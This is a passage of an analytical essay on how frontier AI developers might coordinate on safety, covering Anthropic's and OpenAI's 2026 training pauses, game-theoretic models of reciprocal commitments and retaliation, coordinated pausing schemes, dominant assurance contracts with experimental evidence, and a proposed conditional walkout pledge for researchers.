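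There is no independent measure of what OpenAI lost by stopping work on its best models. The company was short of computing power that month and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so the idle training capacity may have been useful elsewhere in the business, but it's hard to believe that OpenAI lost nothing.

OpenAI drew a different lesson from the experience than Amodei's theory would predict. It argued that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones don't get left behind. A company that expected recruits and customers to make up for its losses would have had less reason to ask for such rules, so OpenAI seems to think that *s* in the table above is well below 2.

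Anthropic announced its own delay the same day. It postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety work. Anthropic also adopted a rule that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving future ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

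Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

Anthropic's delay came second, but it would be unfair to conclude from the dates alone that it was copying. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. But he had also written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Two companies that both followed that advice would slow down at about the same time without either copying the other.

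### Telling copying from common pressure

Amodei's theory can be tested. If it is right, companies that lose many recruits to Anthropic should adopt its practices sooner than companies that lose few. Their interest in a practice should also rise after candidates mention it, not only after a scandal or a new law. Developers presumably keep some record of why candidates turn them down. Comparing those records with the dates of policy changes would provide much better evidence than Amodei's recollections, because he benefits from the story as Anthropic's chief executive.

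Unusual details can also help show whether a rival copied a commitment. Two companies that fear the same danger may well both decide to wait before using a new model for research, but they are unlikely to choose 14 days independently. If a rival adopted the same period before any government asked for it, copying would be the obvious explanation. The parts that safety frameworks share are weaker evidence of copying because METR and the Seoul summit gave all the companies a common starting point.

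What rivals do when the leader weakens its standards also matters. OpenAI's first pause, in July, is evidence that rivals don't simply copy the leader, but it is one case, and OpenAI was under enormous pressure after the hack. A better test would be a year without such pressure in which Anthropic weakened some practice that no law required. If its rivals soon weakened theirs as well, that would suggest Anthropic's example has a strong influence on them, even when it lowers standards.

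On present evidence, Anthropic's example probably helped frameworks spread early, while incidents and political pressure explain most of what happened in 2026. The effect through recruitment may be as strong as Amodei believes, but nobody outside the companies can know.

### Whether following is enough

Even if rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, they may also copy its speed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and so draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race on safety. He thinks this is a poor trade, especially since Amodei admits that a company can exert some of the same influence from second place.

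Amodei answers that AI would advance without Anthropic, possibly in the hands of authoritarian states, so the choice is about who builds it and how. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, made a similar argument with rough numbers. If things have about an 80 percent chance of going right when Anthropic builds the technology quickly, and 60 percent when someone else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

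But those numbers leave out the effect of Anthropic's presence on everyone's speed. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, so that taking part raises the overall chance of success from 60 to about 67 percent. If the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and that lowers the chance by seven percentage points, the gain disappears. Better safety practices at rival companies would raise the chance again, so it matters a great deal whether rivals really follow. The case for leading alone requires the benefit of higher standards at rivals to exceed the harm from faster development, and nobody has measured either effect.

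Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals could match them and still not be safe. The best existential safety grade in the Future of Life Institute's index was a D+. A leader that keeps improving does give its rivals a higher standard to match, and the November delay is an example. But a company only has to be somewhat better than its competitors to win the recruits who care about safety, so market forces reward it for being ahead of them rather than for reaching the level the danger requires. Amodei doesn't claim that market forces are sufficient, and two of the three steps in his September plan need coordination among companies or governments.

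Another problem is that a company's reputation depends on what people can see. Mowshowitz worries that job candidates may praise a practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits value. That does little harm if the practice is good, but companies will compete on appearances if its benefits are mostly for show.

The same doubt applies to larger gestures. Another commenter, Archimedes, asked how anyone could know that the six-week delay was a real sacrifice and not a natural gap between training runs. Others answered that an employee would expose a fake delay, and that Anthropic would be foolish to lose trust for such a small gain. These are decent reasons to believe Amodei about six weeks in 2026, but they weaken as the gain from deception grows. Afterimage, who defended him, made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence.

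Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. A general slowdown would benefit the company in front. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the concern applies less to a delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself, since the leader has the most to lose from one. But it gives rivals a reason to distrust Anthropic's motives, and those that do may wait to see what Anthropic does before giving anything up.

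## The case for committing only while rivals comply

If rivals might put off adopting safeguards while a careful developer pays for its own, that developer can protect itself by making its commitment conditional on theirs. Defenders of reciprocity also make the stronger claim that conditional commitments give rivals a reason not to weaken their own standards.

### What a developer loses by stopping alone

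*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how competition can make companies less careful. A company that cuts its safety work to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut too. If they all do, they end up in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem, like the prisoner's dilemma in the first section.

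One company can't solve this problem by stopping. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued in its 2026 policy that if it fell behind, it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". That argument is convenient for a company that wants to carry on, and it is stronger for longer delays. Anthropic would probably lose little influence in six weeks, but it might lose nearly all of it over several years.

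In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explained why he had led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough that the old policy, as people understood it, would require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also doubted that a lone pause would prompt governments to act. He thought the evidence of danger would probably stay ambiguous for a long time, and Anthropic would seem to be raising a false alarm.

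A commitment that is too demanding for a developer to keep can do harm before the developer has to act on it. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Making a commitment conditional on rivals' compliance lets a developer keep a demanding standard without promising to meet it alone.

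The policy has to state the condition clearly, though. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. He argued that if the promise had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so directly. Karnofsky's reply was fair, since METR's original proposal for such policies included an escape clause. But a condition that few people notice can't deter rivals, because they have to know about it to respond to it.

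Karnofsky himself does not expect reciprocity to achieve much. He thinks a slowdown might be right if the rest of the industry were sure to join in, but he finds that implausible and doesn't see the race as a coordination problem. The claim that reciprocity would achieve a lot therefore needs support from elsewhere.

### "I will if you will"

Much of the support comes from climate policy. Before the Paris climate talks, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015), in *Price carbon — I will if you will*, imagined ten selfish players with $10 each. Each player chooses how much to pledge to a common pot, and a referee collects the pledges, doubles the total and shares it equally. A dollar in the pot returns only 20 cents to the player who gave it, so everyone pledges nothing and keeps $10, although each would end up with $20 if they all pledged everything.

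Now suppose the referee takes from every player only the amount of the lowest pledge. If that is *m* dollars, each player pays *m*, gets back 2*m* and finishes with 10 + *m*. Pledging the full $10 is safe, because nobody pays more than the lowest pledge, and it may raise *m*, so selfish players pledge everything. MacKay and colleagues compare this to a speed limit. Drivers who set their own limits would drive as fast as they liked, but they will accept a common limit lower than almost any of them would choose alone, because it also slows the other drivers.

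Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested the idea on 500 people in Munich. In the main experiments, they formed groups of four whose members had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from a shared project. Each person did best by investing nothing, though all would gain if all invested. Members first chose whether to negotiate, and those who did had three minutes to exchange proposals under one of three rules:

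- **Individual:** each negotiator committed only to their own contribution.
- **Tailored:** the negotiators had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each of them.
- **Uniform:** the lowest amount anyone proposed became the minimum for every negotiator.

The table gives group averages as percentages of the investment that would have been best for everyone together.

| Rule | Invested, with enforcement | Promised, without enforcement | Invested, without enforcement |
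|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 45 | 65 | 34 |
| Tailored | 48 | 25 | 34 |
| Uniform | 83 | 78 | 52 |

The uniform rule worked best even when people could break their promises without penalty, a situation in which standard theory predicts no investment. Backsliding was still common, with people delivering about two-thirds of what they had promised under the uniform rule and about half under the individual rule. Enforcement added 31 percentage points under the uniform rule and 11 under the individual rule, so a common promise makes enforcement more effective but doesn't replace it.

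AI developers would find a uniform rule harder to write than countries negotiating a single carbon price, because a safety framework contains many obligations that are hard to compare. In the Munich experiment, negotiators under the tailored rule reached agreement only 43 percent of the time when enforcement was available. When all four members had identical stakes, the tailored rule did as well as the uniform one, which suggests that unequal parties had trouble finding an obvious deal. A fixed waiting period, like the 14 days Anthropic has adopted, might be simple enough to serve as a common rule. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that one unwilling party would hold everyone to its own low proposal, and suggest starting with a smaller club.

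The climate research is less encouraging about leading alone. *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) reports that in typical experiments where people contribute and then review the results, contributions start at a modest level and fall as people see others taking advantage of them. A unilateral commitment can raise cooperation, but the effect is usually small, especially when the players differ. This is some evidence against Amodei's race to the top, though the players in these experiments didn't compete for staff, as AI developers do.

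### How retaliation could deter backsliding

Schmidt and Ockenfels reshuffled their anonymous groups after every round, so nobody could punish a person who had broken a promise. But AI developers face the same rivals year after year. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each firm gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless, while a firm that is careless against a careful rival gets 5. Suppose the firms play this game every period, and each stays careful until the other is careless, and is then careless forever.

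Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a point next period is worth 0.9 of a point now. A firm that stays careful gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that breaks its promise gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Firms that care at least half as much about the next period as about this one can therefore keep each other careful without a referee. Askell and colleagues make the same point in general terms: repeated dealings make cooperation easier because companies can build trust early and want to avoid retaliation.

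The calculation assumes that the rival notices a breach after one period. If it takes *k* periods, the cheating firm collects 5 points in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 0.5, meaning that a point at the moment of discovery must be worth at least half a point today. A four-period delay requires a δ of about 0.84, and a twelve-period delay about 0.94. Rivals can see at once that a company has released a model without a familiar safeguard, but they may take a long time to learn that it has rushed its internal tests. Reciprocity therefore probably deters visible backsliding much better than hidden backsliding.

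A race that ends with one winner weakens the deterrent further, because δ also reflects the chance of a next period. With a four-period delay, even perfectly patient firms can sustain cooperation only if the chance of the race ending in any given period is below about 16 percent. If both firms know which period is the last, they won't cooperate in any period. Neither can punish the other after the last period, so both will be careless in it. Carelessness in the period before then brings no added punishment, so both will be careless in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

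The chance of winning outright also makes cheating more attractive. If a breach brought 20 points instead of 5, cooperation would require a δ of at least 17/19, or about 0.89, even if the rival noticed after one period. Askell and colleagues accept that very fast progress could make AI development more like a game played once. They also describe a race with no finish, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another and retaliation would still deter cheating. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Developers who share that view have less reason to fear a punishment that would arrive in a few years.

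### Threats a careful company may not want to carry out

With the payoffs above, a firm whose rival has been careless prefers to be careless too, since it gets 1 instead of 0. But if the firm also subtracts *d* points for the danger its own carelessness creates, it gets 1 − *d* by retaliating, and will do so only if *d* is less than 1. The more a developer worries about AI risk, therefore, the less believable its threat to retaliate. Permanent retaliation is also hard to believe because both firms would gain by returning to careful behavior, and a rival that expects forgiveness has less to fear.

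Threatening to drop safeguards if a rival does may be a bad idea even if the rival believes the threat. When the threat fails, two developers drop their safeguards instead of one. If that doubles the danger, the threat helps only if it more than halves the chance that the rival drops its safeguards. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger might not be deterred, and no developer is known to have kept a safeguard for fear that a competitor would abandon its own.

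Some of these problems shrink if retaliation is temporary. A firm that cheats gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in each period of punishment. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ to be at least 0.62. With three periods, δ must be at least 0.54, slightly more than the 0.5 needed when punishment lasts forever. Lowering safety standards for a few periods therefore deters cheating nearly as well as lowering them permanently, and does much less harm if someone has made a mistake. Mistakes are likely, since safety agreements often leave it unclear what counts as a breach. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop an error or misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust.

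Retaliation can also be proportionate, so that a small lapse brings a small response. OpenAI's adjustment clause partly works this way, because it lets the company lower its safeguards but not to the rival's level. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models agreements in which countries match one another's efforts, and finds that these agreements can increase both emission cuts and welfare without extensive monitoring. AI developers would have to agree on how serious a lapse was, which is difficult when they measure safety differently.

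A penalty that doesn't require rivals to weaken their own safeguards seems better still, because punishing a breach then makes nobody less safe. In the one-period game, a fine of 2 points removes the gain from cheating, but the fine must be 4 points if rivals catch only half of all breaches. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) modelled partners who agree on compensation for a breach before they start working together, and found that this could produce substantial cooperation if the cost of arranging the deal stayed within certain limits. AI companies would have difficulty finding someone who could collect the fine.

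### Coordinated pausing

Under the scheme that Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed, a developer responds to a rival's dangerous discovery by becoming more careful. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses the development and release of similar models, and holds back related research.
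3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. The others strengthen theirs where appropriate.
5. Developers resume only when they have met a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The four versions differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

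| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing requirements | Law | A regulator | The regulator |

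Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, and wanted legal requirements eventually. They doubted that developers would sign a binding agreement among themselves. A company could also pay the penalty and carry on, so they suggested tying penalties to revenue.

Under the scheme, one company's failure stops everyone, so each developer has a reason to share safety research that would help its rivals pass. But a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold competitors back, and one that was behind might want a pause to catch up. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms during a pause and leap ahead afterwards. The hardest part is the third step, which asks companies to stop work even though their own models have not failed. A company that carried on would be in the position of the firm that gets 5, so the scheme still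 needs penalties or the prospect of retaliation.

No group of developers is known to have adopted it. The closest thing to a trial was OpenAI's pause on parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, which Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The pause resembled the second step. There is no public sign that rivals took the third step, and Anthropic's delay came only four months later.

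Anthropic had accepted the principle in June, writing that "it would be good for the world to have the option" of a slowdown or pause (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It added that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so (quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation, 2026). This is close to a reciprocal commitment, but an expectation is weaker than a promise, and the systems for verifying a pause did not yet exist. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

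The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), also asked the US government to support work on the missing tools. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing them before the government got involved. In September, Martin still judged in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

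Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators comes closest to the mutual auditor. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals could do the auditor's job. ARC Evals is now called METR, and Amodei names it as an example of an embedded evaluator. However, if the evaluators found a dangerous model at Anthropic, OpenAI would have no duty to stop.

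## How an assurance contract for AI safety would work

An assurance contract is designed to get rivals to make a commitment in the first place. Each party signs an agreement that binds nobody until enough others have signed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the crowdfunding site Kickstarter as an example, since backers pay only if a project reaches its target. The paper also suggests that parties could agree to avoid risky activities "as long as others do the same", and mentions underinvestment in AI safety as a problem of this kind.

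### The plain contract

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town threatened by a flood. Only a dike at least six feet high will hold back the river. A resident who helps while the others stay at home wastes effort worth 100. If the others build the dike, a resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. Residents may therefore decide not to help because they fear wasting their effort or because they hope to free ride, which means benefiting from other people's work without contributing.

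The mayor can deal with the first reason by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up. Nobody's effort then goes to waste, but a resident is still better off staying at home if the others build. So the mayor announces instead that work will start only if everyone agrees to help, which means that a resident who stays at home gets no dike.

Suppose five AI developers are considering a safeguard that costs each of them 10 and is worth 15 to each if enough of them adopt it. A contract to adopt it takes effect only if all five sign. If they do, each firm gains 5 (15 − 10). If any firm refuses, they all get 0.

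Signing is safe because a firm is bound only if the others are. But a firm that expects another to refuse has no particular reason to sign, since it expects a payoff of 0 either way. Everyone signing is an equilibrium, and so is every outcome with three or fewer signatures, because no single firm could make the contract take effect by changing its decision. The contract therefore fails in 26 equilibria and succeeds in one. Tabarrok noted that with 25 people there are more than 33 million equilibria.

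In practice, signing takes some of executives' and lawyers' time. Even that small effort makes refusal the better choice for a firm that expects the contract to fail, and its refusal then helps cause the failure that other pessimistic firms also expected.

### Paying the signers if the deal falls through

Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, adds a sponsor who promises to pay everyone who signed if too few developers sign. The table shows what one of the five developers gets when the promised payment is 1.

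| Other firms that sign | This firm signs | This firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 | 0 |
| Three or fewer | 1 | 0 |

Signing is now better in both rows, so a firm no longer has to guess what its rivals will do. All five sign, the contract succeeds, and the sponsor pays nothing. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which can prevent a bank run and so never cost anything. In theory the payment can be tiny, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing. This sponsor could lose at most 4, if four firms signed and the fifth refused.

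Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that people would understate the value to them of goods they could enjoy without contributing, so no decentralised pricing system could supply the right amount. Tabarrok presents his mechanism as a challenge to that conclusion in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), but he claims success only for some types of goods. His original paper also assumes that someone can work out roughly how large the dike in its example should be.

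### Whether one firm should be able to block the deal

The sponsor might worry that one developer will refuse to sign, and so require only four of the five signatures. The payoffs change if adoption by four firms is enough to make the safeguard worth 15 to everyone.

| Other firms that sign | This firm signs | This firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 | 15 |
| Three | 5 | 0 |
| Two or fewer | 1 | 0 |

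A firm that expects the other four to sign now does best by refusing, because it gets the full benefit without contributing. A firm that expects exactly three others to sign will sign too, since the deal would otherwise fail. So exactly four firms sign and get 5 each, while the fifth gets 15. Tabarrok shows that whenever a contract worth signing requires fewer than all the parties, exactly the required number sign in these equilibria.

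That assumes the firms can work out which of them stays outside, even though each would like to be that firm. Suppose they can't, and each signs with the same probability. With a payment of 1, a firm does equally well by signing or refusing when that probability is about 70 percent, and the contract then gets at least four signatures about 53 percent of the time. A larger payment makes success more likely but no longer guarantees it. The chance is 46 percent without a payment and 63 percent with a payment of 4.

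Requiring unanimity stops free riding but gives the most reluctant firm a veto. A commenter on the forum post *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* didn't want the planet's defence to depend on a unanimous contract, because somebody would refuse for an obscure reason such as worshipping the asteroid. AI developers have more ordinary reasons to refuse, but one refusal would still block the contract. If each of five firms independently had a 90 percent chance of signing, all five would sign 59 percent of the time and at least four would sign 92 percent of the time. But requiring only four signatures also gives each firm a reason to hold out, so the chance of signing wouldn't stay at 90 percent.

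Tabarrok offers a way round this when signers can keep the benefits to themselves. If people who didn't sign can't use the bridge, everyone does best by signing, whatever the threshold. AI developers could share security tools or safety research only with other signatories, but they couldn't keep a lower risk of catastrophe to themselves. In the four-of-five example, signing would be the best choice in every case only if they withheld more than 10 of the 15 points from an outsider. That would be hard to do if the safeguard's main benefit is avoiding a disaster.

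Unanimity therefore probably suits a small group that agrees about the danger. Frontier developers are a small group, but they don't agree.

### Laboratory tests and a hayfield

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten students two minutes to pledge money to a project that needed 300 experimental dollars. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own value. Every project was worth more to its group than it cost.

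| Terms if the campaign failed | Campaigns that reached the target | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund and a 20% bonus | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund and a 20% bonus on pledges from the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The plain contract failed more often than it succeeded. When pledges started slowly, people became less willing to pledge, and most of those campaigns missed their target by a wide margin. A bonus on all pledges encouraged people to wait, and some campaigns fell short in the last few seconds. Restricting the bonus to early pledges reduced the waiting and the sponsor's costs, though the difference in success rates between the two bonuses could be due to chance. Even with the early bonus, a third of campaigns failed, and sponsors had to pay bonuses that in theory they would never owe.

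Those students could pledge any amount, whereas a developer either signs or doesn't. *Breaking Ground* (2026), by Tabarrok with Cason and Zubrickas, is closer to the four-of-five case. Owners of separate assets each chose whether to accept a buyer's offer. No sale went through unless enough of them accepted, and owners could earn more by holding out. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 percent, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often.

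The size of the benefit also matters. In *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) asked students to fund up to six units of a shared good, each worth less than the one before. Units worth twice their cost were funded 80 percent of the time with refunds alone and 95 percent with the best payment scheme. The rates fell to 13 and 45 percent for units worth 1.6 times their cost, and to 1 and 13 percent at 1.4 times. The safeguard in the five-developer example falls between these last two, at 1.5 times its cost. Groups had to fund the units in order, which made the later ones harder to reach, but the results suggest that adding a payment won't secure funding for a deal that is only moderately attractive. The sponsor lost money under four of the five payment schemes.

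Some other results are weaker. Liu and colleagues report that the first laboratory test of refund bonuses, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), found significant improvement only in certain settings and periods. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that automatic refunds, the main attraction of the plain contract, raised average contributions only weakly.

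In 2014 Liu and colleagues also tried the idea outside the laboratory. They mailed 2,000 letters to residents of Rhode Island, asking for money to delay the harvest of a ten-acre hayfield so that grassland birds could nest there. Some letters promised that if the appeal failed, anyone who had pledged a minimum amount would receive $20 or $40. About a quarter of the letters were undeliverable, and 67 people replied, giving $4,377 in total. The promised payment did not significantly change how many people took part, but the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion. Some residents found the offer unexpected, and Liu and colleagues warn that people may wonder why a charity would pay its donors for a failed appeal.

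This evidence modestly supports dominant assurance contracts over plain ones. The laboratory subjects were students playing for about $25 each, and no experiment has tested whether a bonus would influence a company's decision to give up months of development.

### Terms that developers would have to agree on

A contract between AI developers would need a pledge that outsiders could check, such as giving a named evaluator access to every new model by a certain date. Developers could easily sign a promise to "take safety seriously", but it would be so vague that almost nothing they did would break it. They could also pledge to pause after a failed safety test. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

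What companies pledge to do could matter more than how many of them sign. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models companies that divide their effort between safety and capabilities research. When all of them put 25 percent into safety but kept racing, the risk of disaster fell from 75 to 53.6 percent. When they put the same effort into safety but followed a common rule instead of racing, the risk was 4.1 percent. In this model, a contract that covered safety work but not speed would achieve relatively little.

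The threshold could be a number of firms, a share of the industry's computing power, or a list of named companies. Suppose five developers hold 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent of the computing power. A rule that four of the five must join gives the smallest the same weight as the largest. An 80 percent rule gives each of the two largest a veto but can be met without the two smallest. Companies keep their computing capacity secret, though, so they might argue about whether they had reached 80 percent. Naming the essential companies avoids that argument but gives each of them a veto, and a new competitor can make the list obsolete.

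Whichever rule they choose, the trigger has to be precise. OpenAI's charter gives only an example of when the company would help a rival, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) objects that "no goalposts exist" for OpenAI to move.

An independent party would have to hold the signatures and announce when there were enough. It could keep the names secret until then, so that a developer could sign early without showing its rivals how much it was willing to give up. Software could do part of this party's job. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that transfer money when set conditions are met. Such a program could count signatures and pay bonuses, but it couldn't verify that a developer's safeguards worked. The developers would also need to know that competition law allowed the agreement.

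Finding a sponsor may be harder. Tabarrok's sponsor is an entrepreneur who charges the signers when the contract succeeds and keeps the profit. AI developers would be paying for their own safeguards, so the sponsor would profit only if they also paid it a fee. Liu and colleagues suggest charities, researchers or government agencies with enough money and credibility. If each developer had to be offered $100 million to take an interest, the sponsor of a five-firm unanimous contract would need $400 million in reserve. If the contract failed, a charity would have trouble justifying giving that money to some of the world's richest companies.

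The contract also needs a closing date. Without one, it never officially fails, so the payment never falls due and a developer can keep waiting to sign. The experiments suggest paying only those who sign early, perhaps in the first month of a three-month window. The contract would also set a second date, when the duties end.

### Developers that don't value the safeguard at 15

The example assumed that the safeguard was worth 15 to every developer, but developers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose one developer thinks the safeguard is worth only 8. If the contract requires all five signatures and succeeds, that developer loses 2, so without the payment it would refuse to sign. With a payment of 1, it will sign if it thinks the chance that the other four will sign is below one in three, because it expects to collect the payment without having to adopt the safeguard. With a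 payment of 4, it will sign if it thinks the chance is below two in three.

A larger payment therefore attracts more firms that hope the contract will fail. If it succeeds, such a firm is bound to a safeguard it never wanted and has a strong incentive to do the work badly. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* made a similar prediction, adding that people who had pledged only for the bonus might try to sabotage the contract. The sponsor could discourage insincere firms by paying only those that had already begun preparing the safeguard, but sincere firms would then face the risk of wasted work that the contract was meant to remove.

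Tabarrok also studied the case where people know only how much they themselves value the good. If those values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sponsor's most profitable contract succeeds only half the time in a large group. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. The sponsor of an AI safety contract would have only a handful of developers to assess, but how much each developer values a safeguard depends on its private beliefs about danger, which it may understate to get easier terms.

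### Signing once and complying every year

AI safety takes continuing work, unlike a dike, which needs no further effort from its builders once it is finished. Developers have to keep testing their models, guarding the weights and updating their safeguards, and every year they could save money by doing less.

If an assurance contract takes effect only when all five developers sign, none of them gains by refusing, because a single refusal stops the whole agreement. But a developer can still gain by signing and later failing to do the work. Suppose one quietly drops the safeguard, which saves it 10. If the other four carry on, and their efforts still give everyone a benefit of 12, the developer that cheated gets 12 while each honest one gets 2. If the benefit instead vanished as soon as one developer stopped, each would prefer to continue as long as it expected the others to.

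*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a similar problem in a model of one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, both companies could do better and the system could be safer if they could rely on each other. But the second company can change its plans "in the final hour", so the two don't reach that outcome without regulation. Both would be willing to pay for something that held them to an agreement.

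The contract could last for one year and lapse unless enough developers signed again. That would limit the harm from a badly written pledge and let the signatories adjust their duties as AI models improved. If safety research keeps advancing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, limits that suit one year can be too strict the next. Renewal would not stop developers cheating during the year. That takes rewards, penalties or law, because the contract's payment only encourages developers to join.

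### What developers have signed so far

No frontier developer is known to have signed an assurance contract on safety, with or without a payment. Six companies signed the same text in the White House accord of September 2026, but none of its reported terms suspends one company's duties until enough others have signed, and nobody promised to compensate the signatories if the deal fell through. The accord asks each company for internal controls, a team to check that they work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

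Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if they *all* have strong safety measures is like a contract with a unanimity rule. But it is part of Anthropic's own policy, and no competitor has signed it.

### A conditional pledge for researchers

Employees could also form an assurance contract without their companies. In May 2026 a forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed that individual researchers promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each frontier developer made the same promise. The post left both numbers open and provisionally listed the developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could keep the promise by taking leave, walking out, or coming to work but working only on safety.

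Organisers would first survey employees, asking whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what was stopping them. If enough were interested, the organisers would build a secure website to collect real names and verify where people worked. The site would publish a running total of signatories for each company, under a disguised company name. It would reveal the signatories' names only when the pledge took effect.

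This is a plain assurance contract, with no payment to signers if it fails. It gives each company's workforce a veto, because the pledge takes effect only if at least *N* people sign at every one of the seven companies. Even if each workforce independently had a 90 percent chance of reaching *N*, all seven would do so only 48 percent of the time. Researchers could see from the public totals that others had signed, but a slow start could put them off, as it did people in the crowdfunding experiment.

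The practical obstacles are serious. The post's author knew of no risk-free way to confirm that someone works at a company without alerting the employer. The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, which would mean finding a university or similar partner. People who walked out could lose their jobs, and those on some US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond losing their jobs. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the threshold easier to reach, but might make Western researchers less willing to sign.

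One commenter questioned whether a walkout would slow progress much if computing power and data mattered more than researchers. The commenter also estimated that the developers they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. The author replied that companies were generally thought to still need their researchers, but conceded that the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending.

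The author wasn't able to lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. Two months later, Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, were among those who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition (Fortune, 2026), but it didn't require any of them to stop work. The proposed survey was meant to find out how many people would sign a promise to walk out.

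## The case that conditional promises sink to the least careful developer

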